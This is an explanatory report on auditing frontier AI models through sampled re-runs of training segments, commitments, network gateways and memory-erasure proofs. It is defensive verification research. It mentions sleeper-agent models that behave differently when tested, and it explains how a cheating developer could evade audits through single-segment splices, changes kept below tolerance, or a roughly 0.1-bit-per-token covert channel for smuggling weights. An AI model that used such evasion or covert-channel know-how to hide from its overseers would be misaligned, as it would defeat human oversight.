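# Verifying AI models too large to retrain: sampled checks and how they could scale with capability

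## Why a frontier model cannot be rebuilt, and what a sampled check replaces

A sampled check is an audit in which an outside party repeats a few randomly chosen pieces of the computation behind an AI model and compares the results with records that the model's developer kept. Researchers propose such checks for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Outsiders mostly have to trust what developers tell them about which data went into a model, how much computation the training took, and whether the model on sale is the one that passed the safety tests. In a sampled check, the *developer* trains or runs the model and must show that its claims are true. The *auditor*, perhaps a regulator, a customer or an inspector from another country, checks those claims. Technical papers often call them the prover and the verifier.

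Sampling is a second-best check. The direct way to check a build process is to repeat it and see whether it produces the same result, as people now do for ordinary software.

### How anyone can check ordinary software

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, which computers run. Most users download only the binary, so reading the source does not protect them if an attacker tampers with the step in between. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) gives the example of SolarWinds, where attackers inserted malicious code into the company's Orion product during compilation. The resulting breach, disclosed in December 2020, reached several branches of the US government.

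A reproducible build closes this gap. *Definitions*, from Reproducible Builds, the non-profit project that popularised the idea, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the binary bit for bit. Several people compile the source independently and compare hashes of their results. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A user whose download has a different hash should refuse to run it. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, uses the separate term "verified reproducible build" for software that third parties have actually rebuilt.

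Getting there took years because build tools write incidental details of the machine into the binary, such as the date, the folder's name, and the order in which the disk listed the files. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system with more than 30,000 software packages, tracked these down by building every package twice in deliberately different surroundings, with the second machine's clock set 18 months ahead. Lamb and Zacchiroli report that by 2021, over 95% of the packages in its development branch could pass this test. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages" and that its software now blocks new packages that fail. In a follow-up, Debian allowed for exceptions, which it hopes will become fewer.

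### What a training run is

A model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step many times, each time with the next batch of examples from the training data. In each step, the program runs the model on the batch, measures how wrong the predictions are and works out which direction each weight should move to reduce the error. A rule called the optimizer then moves all the weights a little.

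*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model with 1.61 billion weights. Its training took 80,957 steps on 48 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. In the main stage, each step took about 28 seconds and covered 4.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

The developer periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the run at one moment. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what a checkpoint must hold besides the weights for training to resume from it: the optimizer's running averages, the position in the schedule of step sizes, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, training can continue along a different path even though the saved weights look plausible.

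A *segment* is the stretch of training between two checkpoints. Open-1B's developers released a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so their run has about 810 segments. The *training record* is everything that describes the run: the data order, settings, code, random seeds and checkpoints. The weights stay fixed once training ends. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce answers.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) matches training code with source code, training data with the outside components a program depends on, training with the build, and the finished model with the binary. The equivalent of rebuilding a program from source and comparing hashes would be to retrain the model from the start, following the training record, and compare hashes.

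### Why the same test fails at the frontier

Shavit (2023) considers and rejects this test in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a way to enforce rules on large training runs. One reason is cost, since a full repeat needs as much computation as the original. The most expensive run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, according to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026.

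An auditor would have to repeat only the final training run, not the experiments before it, which cost more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The richest developers could probably afford to repeat a final run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026. Even then, the auditor would need either a comparable cluster of its own or a reason to trust the developer's.

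Secrecy is a separate obstacle, because a frontier developer treats its data, settings and weights as trade secrets, whereas Debian's source code is public. The developer could not hand over some of the data even if it wanted to. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, notes that many training collections contain personal information, or material that the law lets a developer mine but not pass on.

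Computers also round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. A machine that keeps four digits computes (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1000, because it rounds away each 0.4, but computes 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1001. Different chips add in different orders, so an honest repeat of the training on other hardware drifts away from the original.

Shavit's remaining reason is that even if retraining reproduced the weights, this would not prove that the developer's training record was true. A dishonest developer might construct a false record that leads to the same weights as the true one. In the simplest case, the developer claims that the weights are the random starting point and that no training has happened yet.

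Open-1B shows, at small scale, that the arithmetic of training can be made exactly reproducible. Donaghy and colleagues forced every sum in the run into a fixed order, so anyone can now replay any single step on an ordinary computer and get the published result to the last bit. This made training on the full cluster about five times slower than with standard optimised software. Secrecy was not an obstacle, because the developers published all the data. The amount of computation still was, and they call a replay of the whole run on one machine infeasible and ask many volunteers to certify single steps instead.

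Their own speed measurements suggest that a server with eight high-end GPUs would need about 116 days for the full 400 billion tokens, which a funded auditor could manage. But GPT-3, from 2020, took roughly a hundred times as much computation as Open-1B, going by Shavit's figure for GPT-3 and the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Frontier training runs have grown a great deal since then.

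### Hatta's proposal: rebuild only parts

Hatta's paper, from June 2026, tries to carry the reproducible build over to AI regardless. Its starting point is copyleft, the kind of software licence under which anyone who passes on a program must pass on its source code on the same terms. Copyleft worked, Hatta argues, because the source really did determine the binary. In AI nothing a developer publishes has that relation to the weights, so the duty should attach to reproducibility itself. The proposal is aimed at artificial general intelligence, which Hatta defines as a system capable of improving or replicating itself, though most of it applies to current models too. It has seven requirements:

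1. Declare every input in machine-readable form, including the exact training data, the settings, the optimizer's state at each checkpoint, and the software and hardware.
2. Make training deterministic. Where scale rules that out, state how large a numerical difference is admissible and which statistical test certifies it.
3. Tie the run to named hardware, or ship software that removes the differences between chips.
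4. Set up third parties that retrain published models, or at least re-run their inference, and publish the hashes.
5. Keep a signed log, open only to additions, of every change that a self-improving system makes to itself.
6. Ensure that a system which rewrites its own training code remains reproducible afterwards. Hatta calls this a research target and knows of no design that demonstrably meets it.
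7. Keep the whole regime affordable.

The seventh matters most here. Hatta reasons that people will ignore any duty they cannot afford, and that full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter frontier model is, at 2026 prices, "not a meaningful obligation to impose on most actors". A realistic regime would therefore begin with small, single-domain models and limit the cost of determinism, for instance by enforcing it only for the work that needs it. It would also tolerate what Hatta calls "verifiable-by-sampling" arrangements, in which third parties rebuild only subsets of the training trajectory.

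Hatta also wants duties to fit a model's scale and domain and to be phased in as the tools mature, with neutral consortia doing the checking. This is partly to address the worry that such duties favour large firms. Hatta asks for at least the first four requirements for systems in government procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine.

Hatta does not say how many pieces a third party should rebuild, how long they should be, who picks them, or what happens when one fails to match. The scaling principle also poses a difficulty, because it fits duties largely to what developers can afford, and the most capable models are the most expensive to reproduce. Affordability alone would give those models the lightest checks, so any rule that increases checking with capability needs another basis.

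Shavit had already described how an auditor could rebuild a subset of a training run, borrowing from a 2021 scheme called proof of learning. The auditor picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains through the recorded batches and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end, accepting a small numerical difference. Shavit's version is only a design. Xia and colleagues have run something similar, but only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and the models they audited had at most 7 billion weights. In their system, the developer seals the whole record before the auditor draws the sample, so the developer cannot alter just the segments it knows the auditor will check.

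An auditor who samples gives up certainty about the whole run in exchange for a calculable chance of catching a violation of a given size. That chance can be low. If one of 200 steps is false, an auditor who checks ten at random has only a 5% chance of catching it.

### Four claims, and what to sample for each

The discussion so far concerns one claim, that *the recorded procedure produced these weights*. Developers also make other claims, often in the same document. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that readers have to take model cards, the information sheets that accompany published models, at face value. An auditor who wants to verify them has to decide first which claim to check, because each requires sampling something different.

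An auditor can check the claim about procedure by sampling segments of the training record. Aguirre and Millet (2024) observe in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that even an auditor who holds both the weights and the declared inputs cannot be sure that the weights came from those inputs.

Even if that check succeeds, customers may be talking to a different model. Aguirre and Millet describe a provider who lets an auditor certify one model and then puts another into production, and users have no way to tell. Perfect evidence about training would not reveal the switch. To test whether *the audited model produced these outputs*, the auditor needs a sample of the service's actual answers and the requests that prompted them, and must re-run inference on the audited weights.

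A third, negative kind of claim is that the developer ran nothing else. Sampling the records cannot verify this, even in principle, because undeclared work is missing from them. Shavit concedes that companies that voluntarily publish hashed records of their training runs would not prove that they had trained no undisclosed models.

The auditor has to sample hardware instead. In Shavit's design, at random moments, AI chips save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. Inspectors examine a random selection of chips and demand a training record that accounts for each fingerprint. A register of chip owners helps prevent anyone from hiding chips. The guarantee covers only chips that the inspectors know about and that have the necessary security features. Shavit acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may be impossible to retrofit or even find.

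Whether *the model behaves acceptably* can depend on the situation, so the auditor samples prompts and tasks and watches what the model does. Aguirre and Millet warn that a developer can build a model to do well on known tests and act differently in use. They cite an Anthropic experiment that deliberately produced such a "sleeper agent". A verified training record helps a little, because it can expose a developer who trained on the test questions.

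A sampled check cannot replace the behavioural tests, though. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data from the scope of their audit if the developer has openly committed to it, because a re-run of that training will match the record perfectly. Donaghy and colleagues accept the same limit for Open-1B. An auditor can learn from an exact replay which biases the data may have introduced, but the biases are still in the model.

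## How many samples an auditor needs

Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to decide the smallest violation it wants to catch. That size can be a share of the run, such as 1% of the segments, or a fixed number, such as 100 segments. The choice hardly matters in a short run, but in a run with a million segments, catching a violation of 100 segments takes a hundred times as many checks as catching a violation of 1%.

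### When a share of the run is false

A segment is false if an exact re-run does not lead to the checkpoint at its end. Suppose that a share p of all segments is false. A segment that the auditor picks at random is then honest with probability 1 − p, and k random picks are all honest with probability (1 − p)^k. The *detection probability*, the chance that at least one pick is false, is the remainder:

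detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the segments are false, 100 checks will detect at least one with a probability of 63%, 299 checks with 95% and 459 with 99%. If only 0.1% are false, it takes 2,995 checks to reach 95%. The number of checks needed for 95% is about three divided by the false share.

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so an auditor looking for a 1% share of bad segments needs 299 checks whether the run has ten thousand segments or ten million. Similarly, a pollster needs no more respondents in India than in Belgium. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, uses this property to check files in cloud storage. In its example, a storage company has corrupted 1% of a customer's 10,000 blocks, and a customer who asks for proof of 460 random blocks has a better than 99% chance of detecting the corruption.

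When the gain from cheating is proportional to the amount of cheating, an auditor should aim to catch cheating above a certain share of the work. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed spot checks for clients who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model, and tried them on models of up to 14 billion weights. Such a provider could skip part of the training and bill for all of it. For a model with 8 billion weights, they calculate that re-running 5% of the recorded work would have a 99.3% chance of exposing a provider who skipped half the steps, and an 87.3% chance of exposing one who skipped a quarter. A provider who skipped one step in a thousand would probably go undetected, but would save almost nothing.

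A detection probability of 95% means that the audit would catch 95% of developers who cheated on the stated scale. It is not the chance that a developer who passes is honest, which also depends on how common cheating is. If one developer in ten cheats, only about one in 180 of those who pass has cheated. If nine in ten cheat, it is almost one in three. The target need not be 95%. Nuclear inspectors aim for between 20% and 90%, depending on the material, according to *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017).

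### When a few false segments are enough

Some violations, such as planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave), do not have to grow with the run. Jin and colleagues take their numbers from an earlier backdoor experiment that used 1,401 poisoned training examples. In their set-up, these examples would fall into at least 22 blocks of four steps each, and checking a random 10% of the blocks where data enters would catch the attack 90% of the time. If the same 1,401 examples also worked in a run a hundred times as long, the auditor would still have to check 10% of those blocks, which would mean checking a hundred times as many.

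The general formula uses the number of segments N, the number of false ones d, and the chance b that the auditor is willing to take of missing them all. If the auditor checks n of the N segments, any particular false segment escapes with probability 1 − n/N. All d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

The formula comes from a 1982 manual of the IAEA, the international nuclear watchdog. In one of the manual's examples, inspectors need to check 470 of 12,000 uranium items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 75 false ones. The formula is approximate because the escapes are not quite independent. Each honest segment the auditor draws leaves fewer honest ones for the next draw. The formula errs slightly on the safe side. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*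 found that it gives at most three checks too many in all cases relevant to nuclear inspections.

The expression in brackets depends only on b and d, so the auditor has to check a constant fraction of the run, and the number of checks grows in proportion to N. The table gives the rounded number of checks needed for a 95% probability of detection.

| Violation | Run of 10,000 segments | Run of 1,000,000 segments |
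|---|---|---|
| 1% of segments false | 295 | 300 |
| 100 segments false | 295 | 29,500 |
| 10 segments false | 2,590 | 259,000 |
| 1 segment false | 9,500 | 950,000 |

With 100 false segments, the auditor has to repeat about 3% of the computation, however long the run is. If the auditor pays the same price for computing as the developer did, checking a $500 million run would cost about $15 million, which might be affordable. The fraction rises to 26% with ten false segments and to 95% with only one, when sampling saves little compared with repeating the whole run.

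A developer who understands this will falsify as few segments as possible, which Jin and colleagues identify as the attacker's best strategy. In principle one is enough, because the developer could secretly train the model further on forbidden data, insert the resulting weights into the record at a single point, and continue honestly. Every other segment would pass. Jin and colleagues calculate that, for the 8-billion-weight model, a provider who tampers with 10% of the weights at a single step has an even chance of escaping an auditor who re-runs half of the computation.

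The auditor has some ways to improve these odds. A large splice may show up as an implausible jump between two checkpoints, which the auditor can look for without re-running anything. Some violations also have to appear in particular parts of the computation. Poisoned data, for example, must enter through the model's first layers. Jin and colleagues divide the computation by layer as well as by step, so a client can check only the blocks where data enters. They calculate that if a provider poisons a tenth of the data, a uniform sample of 20% of all blocks would catch it only 36% of the time. A sample of 10% of all blocks, drawn only from the entry blocks, would catch it 98% of the time, because entry blocks are only about an eighth of the total and the sample covers most of them.

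Shorter segments can also reduce the number of steps an auditor has to re-run. Suppose 100 consecutive steps of Open-1B's training were false. They could fill exactly one of its 810 segments, and the auditor would then have to re-run 770 segments, or 77,000 steps, for a 95% chance of catching them. If the auditor could start from any single step, re-running 2,390 random steps would give the same chance, but somebody would have to store or reconstruct the model's state at every step. Shorter segments don't help against a splice, because a splice takes up one step however finely the auditor divides the run.

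Ateniese and colleagues faced the same difficulty with stored files, where spot checks become impractical if the server has damaged only one block. They add redundancy so that the owner can reconstruct a few damaged blocks from the others. Anyone trying to destroy data permanently must then corrupt many blocks, which a modest sample will detect. Training has no obvious equivalent, because an honest segment elsewhere in the run does not repair a false one.

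The same arithmetic applies when the auditor samples chips, as in Shavit's design. If the total number of chips grows a hundredfold, the auditor needs about a hundred times as many inspections to catch a hidden run that uses the same number of chips. A hidden run that uses more chips takes fewer inspections to catch.

The d an auditor should plan for depends on how little cheating is enough to produce a dangerous model or defeat the purpose of an agreement, which statistics cannot determine. Cankaya leaves this question open in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about checks between rival states. Cankaya asks experts what scale of evasion would matter, and whether undermining an agreed slowdown would take several covert training runs or fewer. An auditor who plans for 100 false segments when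 ten are enough will re-run 3% of the computation and have only a 26% chance of detecting the cheating.

### What the numbers depend on

All of these figures hold only if the auditor chooses at random and the developer cannot predict the choice. If the developer knows that the auditor never checks the last tenth of a run, it can put the false segments there, and no number of checks elsewhere will detect them. In the system of Jin and colleagues, as in the audit by Xia and colleagues, the provider therefore has to seal its records before the draw. If the client starts checking during training, the provider can see how often it checks and which blocks it seems to prefer, and adjust its cheating to match. Jin and colleagues advise clients to change their sampling strategy often in that case or, better, to wait until training has finished.

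The figures also depend on a false segment always failing when the auditor re-runs it. Nuclear inspectors can miss a false item even when they check it, because their instruments are imprecise. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines the chance that inspectors select a false item with the chance that they recognise it as false. In the simple formula, if an auditor recognises a false segment with probability q, p becomes p × q. If q is one half and 1% of segments are false, 299 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one false segment, instead of 95%. Reaching 95% takes 598 checks.

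Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that each re-run gives the auditor a new chance to spot the fraud. If the developer keeps every change below the *tolerance*, the small numerical difference that the auditor accepts, every false segment passes, however many the auditor checks. The developer can therefore choose between a few large falsifications and many small ones, which are easier to find but harder to recognise. Bevill and colleagues assume that a thief will take whichever number of items gives inspectors the lowest chance of success, and inspectors plan for that number. An auditor of AI training would have to do the same. Tightening the tolerance could catch smaller changes, but it would also lead the auditor to accuse more honest developers.

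The records must also be complete, since the detection probability for undeclared work is zero at any sample size.

### When a likely catch is enough to deter

Ticket inspectors check only a few passengers, and most people pay anyway. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models Munich's public transport and shows that dodging the fare stops being worthwhile once the chance of a check exceeds the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would have to check more than one passenger in twenty.

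An audit can also rely on deterrence if the developer has something to lose. Cryptographers traditionally designed their methods either for participants who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, or for malicious ones who will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added a type in between, the *covert adversary*, who is willing to cheat but not if others are likely to find out. They had in mind companies, politicians and diplomats for whom being caught would be too embarrassing. Their method guarantees that anyone who attempts to cheat faces at least a set probability of detection, called the deterrence factor, though a lucky cheat still gets away with everything.

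The protection takes less computation if cheating need not be caught every time. In one method, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies, with a matching precaution for the inputs, give a deterrence factor of one half, and ten copies give about nine tenths.

How high the factor has to be depends on the stakes. Let G be what the developer gains from undetected cheating, L what it loses on detection, and D the detection probability. Honest behaviour brings neither gain nor loss. Cheating brings G with probability 1 − D and costs L with probability D, so on average it is worth (1 − D)G − DL. This is negative, and cheating does not pay, if

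D > G / (G + L)

Avenhaus derives this condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. He reports that officials often object to such models for treating a state that has ratified a treaty as a potential cheat. He replies that nobody can show that honesty is a state's best choice without working out what would happen if it cheated.

Combining the condition with the sampling formulas shows how much checking deterrence requires:

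| Gain compared with loss | D must exceed | Checks if 1% of segments are false | Fraction to re-run if one segment is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 4.8% | 5 | 4.8% |
| Equal | 50% | 69 | 50% |
| 9 times | 90% | 230 | 90% |
| 99 times | 99% | 459 | 99% |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 688 | 99.9% |

The top row could describe a firm that saves $50 million by skipping some of the training it promised, but stands to lose $1 billion in fines and contracts if caught. If the fraud affects 1% of the run, five random checks are enough to make it unprofitable on average. If that share stays fixed, each tenfold rise in the gain adds only about 230 checks.

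The lower rows better fit a government that expects a secretly trained model to give it a lasting military lead, and expects only sanctions if a rival finds out. If the lead is worth 99 times as much to it as avoiding the sanctions, the auditor needs a detection probability above 99%. If the violation fits into a single segment, the auditor would have to re-run nearly all of training. A firm could be in a similar position if it believed the next model would determine who dominates the industry, or if it was close to bankruptcy and had little to lose.

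The condition also assumes that a cheat loses the gain if caught. Aumann and Lindell distinguish a weaker version of their guarantee, in which a caught cheat may keep the stolen information, from a stronger one in which it learns nothing. After an AI audit, the developer may well still have the weights. It then gains G whether or not it is caught and loses L only if caught, so the condition becomes D > G/L. If the gain is at least as large as the loss, no audit can deter cheating, even one that re-runs every segment. Waiting until training has finished is the safest way to keep the sample unpredictable, but by then the forbidden model exists, so the penalty has to include deleting it or forbidding its use, in a way that outsiders can enforce.

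Cankaya is more hopeful about rival states. An auditor needs to catch a covert adversary only once, so random sampling should take far fewer resources than defending against an openly hostile opponent. This argument is good for cheating that has to continue. A state that breaks the rules every year, with a 20% chance of being caught each time, has an 89% chance of being caught within ten years. The argument is weaker for a single training run, because the state can stop afterwards.

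Cankaya also warns that an auditor can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the developer cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit or the auditor's software made a mistake. If a cheating developer can pass off half of all detections as malfunctions, a 90% chance of detection deters no better than a 45% chance. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure for disclosing more information step by step until it is clear whether the cause was error or malice.

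Better evidence of cheating would also help. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends Aumann and Lindell's model so that a party who detects cheating also obtains a certificate that it can publish to convince others, and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that the certificate makes cheaters fear public humiliation or legal consequences so much more that even a small deterrence factor is enough. In the condition above, the certificate raises L. It would probably deter a firm, which has customers and a regulator, more than a government that no court can punish.

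The developer's belief about D matters as much as D's true value. A developer who thinks the auditor checks three segments will cheat even if the auditor checks three hundred. In a version of the treaty game that includes false alarms, Avenhaus finds that an inspector who only chooses whether to verify cannot prevent all cheating, but one who credibly announces its procedure beforehand can. An auditor should therefore publish how many segments it will check and keep secret only which ones.

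## Records an auditor can sample from

An auditor can use a random sample to learn only about the collection it comes from. If a developer can rewrite a record after learning that the auditor wants to see it, the developer can make any record pass. If the developer leaves a record out, the auditor can never draw it. The developer therefore has to lock its records before the draw, and the records have to cover everything its machines did. Cryptography solves the problem of rewritten records with little computation. Ensuring that the records are complete is much harder, and most proposed solutions are still designs or early experiments.

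### Fixing the records before the draw

A *commitment* is a hash of a record, which the developer gives the auditor before sharing the record itself. With a good hash function, nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record, or find a different record with the same hash. The auditor can't read the record yet but will notice if the developer later presents an altered one.

A training run can have thousands of checkpoints. The developer could send one hash for each, but a *Merkle tree* combines them all into a single hash. Take a run with four checkpoints, A, B, C and D:

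- a, b, c and d are the hashes of the four checkpoints.
- P is the hash of a and b joined together, and Q is the hash of c and d joined together.
- R, the root, is the hash of P and Q joined together.

The developer sends the auditor only R, which is 32 bytes long with the common hash function SHA-256. If the auditor later asks for C, the developer sends C, d and P. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get Q, and combines P with Q to get the root. If the result equals R, then C is the checkpoint that the developer had in third place when it sent R. The auditor still can't read A, B or D. To open one checkpoint out of a million, the developer needs to send only 20 extra hashes, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it.

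To test a segment, the auditor needs the checkpoints at both ends and the data in between, so the tree has to cover the data order, code and settings too. The audit then has four steps:

1. **Commit.** The developer sends the root, and both sides note the time.
2. **Draw.** The auditor picks items at random. This is the *challenge*.
3. **Open.** The developer supplies those items and the hashes that link them to the root.
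4. **Check.** The auditor compares the hashes and re-runs the computation.

Cankaya treats it as an outright failure if a developer can't produce an item or produces one that doesn't match its hash. If the hash matches but the re-run gives a different result, the two sides have to investigate. The rule for missing items has to be strict because a developer could otherwise report a broken disk whenever the auditor drew a false segment.

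The sample has to be drawn after the developer commits to its records, in a way the developer can't predict. Calculating the sample from the root itself fails this requirement, although the root looks random and using it saves a round of messages. The developer can change a meaningless detail in its records, see which items the new root selects, and repeat this until the sample misses the false segments. If the audit has a 95% chance of detecting them, this takes twenty attempts on average, at a fraction of a second each.

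If the auditor used its own random numbers, the developer might suspect it of picking whatever it was most curious about. A *coin-flip protocol* avoids this suspicion. Each side chooses a secret number and sends the other a hash of it, and they reveal the numbers only after exchanging hashes. If the developer chose 0110 and the auditor 1010, the result has a 1 wherever the digits differ, which gives 1100, or twelve in binary, so the auditor opens item 12. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. Real numbers would be much longer, so that nobody could guess them from the hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses this protocol for a related purpose in a device that records a data centre's traffic.

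A hash protects only data that nobody can guess. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, from a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens. An auditor who received a hash of each token could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and use them to look up the text. Hashing several tokens together as a bundle makes this harder. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that with one specialised chip and a month of computing, an auditor could decode meaningful text from bundles of up to about seven tokens, so they suggest bundles of at least ten. Very large bundles are also a problem, because the auditor can only open a whole bundle. If one hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would mean re-running all of that traffic.

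In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné and two colleagues (2026) propose a design in which the developer commits to a specification of the training run before training begins. The auditor later compares the specification with observed traffic between machines.

Commitments also stay useful for years. Cankaya notes that the auditor can recheck old records with better software as long as the developer keeps the underlying data. Someone who falsifies a record today therefore has to guess what future software could detect.

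### What the records cost to store

The hashes of a training run take up almost no space, but the data they are computed from can take up a lot. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights. A weight usually occupies two bytes, so one snapshot of a model that size takes 810 GB, and snapshots of 100 steps take 81 TB. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger because it also includes the optimizer's running averages. A typical optimizer keeps two per weight, often at four bytes each, which brings a full checkpoint to about 4 TB and 100 of them to about 405 TB.

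Cankaya and colleagues put the price of a 28 TB hard drive at about €500 in early 2026. At that price, drives for 100 full checkpoints cost around €7,000. Saving every step of a million-step run would cost about €72 million in drives, and the cluster would have to write 4 TB at every step. Saving every hundredth step would cut the drive cost to about €700,000, which is small compared with the cost of such a run.

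With exactly reproducible training, the developer could hash every step, save every hundredth and recompute the others when the auditor asks for them. The auditor could then check single steps, which take far less re-running than whole segments. But this would mostly shift the work to the developer. In the earlier example of Open-1B, the auditor needed 2,390 random steps to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 false steps. Those 2,390 steps would be spread over nearly all of the 810 segments, so the developer would have to replay about two thirds of the run to reconstruct them.

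Records of inference accumulate for as long as the model is in use. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the worst case for a data centre with 100,000 chips that together produce 200 million tokens per second. Assuming that each token travels in its own 200-byte message, the data centre would send out 1,260 petabytes (PB) a year, and the auditor would receive up to 200 PB of hashes. Drives for the developer's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. A token fits into three bytes, so the tokens alone would come to about 19 PB.

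### Work that never enters the records

If a developer owns 100,000 chips, keeps accurate records for 90,000 of them and secretly trains a model on the other 10,000, an auditor could re-run every step in those records and find nothing wrong.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared from undeclared work. For declared work, the auditor checks whether the developer produced the models and outputs as it says, and whether they have the required properties. For undeclared work, the auditor checks whether the records account for everything that known data centres did, and whether anyone has a hidden data centre.

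One paper describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. It draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Rivals may distrust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
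| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors help estimate total computing, and the declared work must add up to it | Technical problems remain, and the analysis probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
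| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties can hardly verify the findings |

Baker and colleagues consider the layers largely independent and think that each, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. If the layers are independent, six that each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation would together have a 98% chance. But some violations defeat several layers at once. A secret data centre has no taps or meters, so only people who know about it or agencies looking for it could expose it.

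The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so governments could introduce them first. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and some of that research has since begun.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would sit between a data centre's network and the outside world. It would hash all data passing in either direction and send the auditor only the hashes, while the developer keeps the data. Later, the auditor would pick hashes at random, and the developer would have to supply the matching data to a secure evaluation room and show that the declared work produces exactly that traffic.

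The gateway aims to keep the results of undeclared work inside the data centre, though it doesn't prevent the work itself. A developer that tried to send out the weights of a secretly trained model would leave a hash that couldn't be traced to any declared work. It would also struggle to offer the secret model to customers through the gateway, since a re-run on the declared model would give different answers.

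Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The auditor's processor computes the hashes. An optical splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre that divides a beam of light, gives the developer a copy of everything that processor sends, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that none of its secrets are leaving with them. Messages can also be hidden in ordinary traffic, for instance in technical fields that can take any value. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers from the joint coin flip and releases the data on a fixed schedule.

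The largest remaining gap is in the AI's answers. If re-runs don't match the original exactly, the auditor has to tolerate small deviations, which gives the developer some freedom over which tokens it sends. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the developer could use this freedom to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the developer controls all the answers. Still, a secret training run takes much longer than three days, so in this case the gateway would hardly delay the developer. Exact re-runs could largely close the gap.

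The design also assumes that data has no other way out of the building, such as a hidden radio link, and guards and sensors would have to ensure this. Nobody has built the whole gateway yet. The team's software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, about one 8,000th of the estimated traffic of a data centre with 100,000 chips. But engineers have already built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and stock exchanges use similar taps to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes a pilot it is already building, which combines network taps with re-runs on a rack of H200 chips.

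Training is harder to monitor with network taps than inference is. According to Cankaya, chips that serve customers can work in closed groups of a few hundred, with a tap on each group's connection to the outside. The chips in a training run exchange far more data with one another, so the auditor would have to either treat the whole cluster as one group or tap its very fast internal links. On those links, the auditor could probably only sample the traffic.

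### Wiping the memory

A secret training run has to store its weights between steps. If the developer must erase the cluster's entire memory from time to time, and a gateway stops the developer from moving the weights elsewhere first, the run loses its progress.

To verify the developer's claim that the memory is empty, the auditor has the developer fill it with random-looking data that nobody can compress. The auditor then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations under a tight time limit. If the developer had kept anything else in memory, the new data would not all fit, and some answers would be missing. The auditor calculates how many locations to check with the same formula it uses for false segments.

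Computer scientists first developed such proofs of erasure to clear malware from small devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested several protocols on cheap internet-connected devices and found them feasible, though slow devices needed several seconds.

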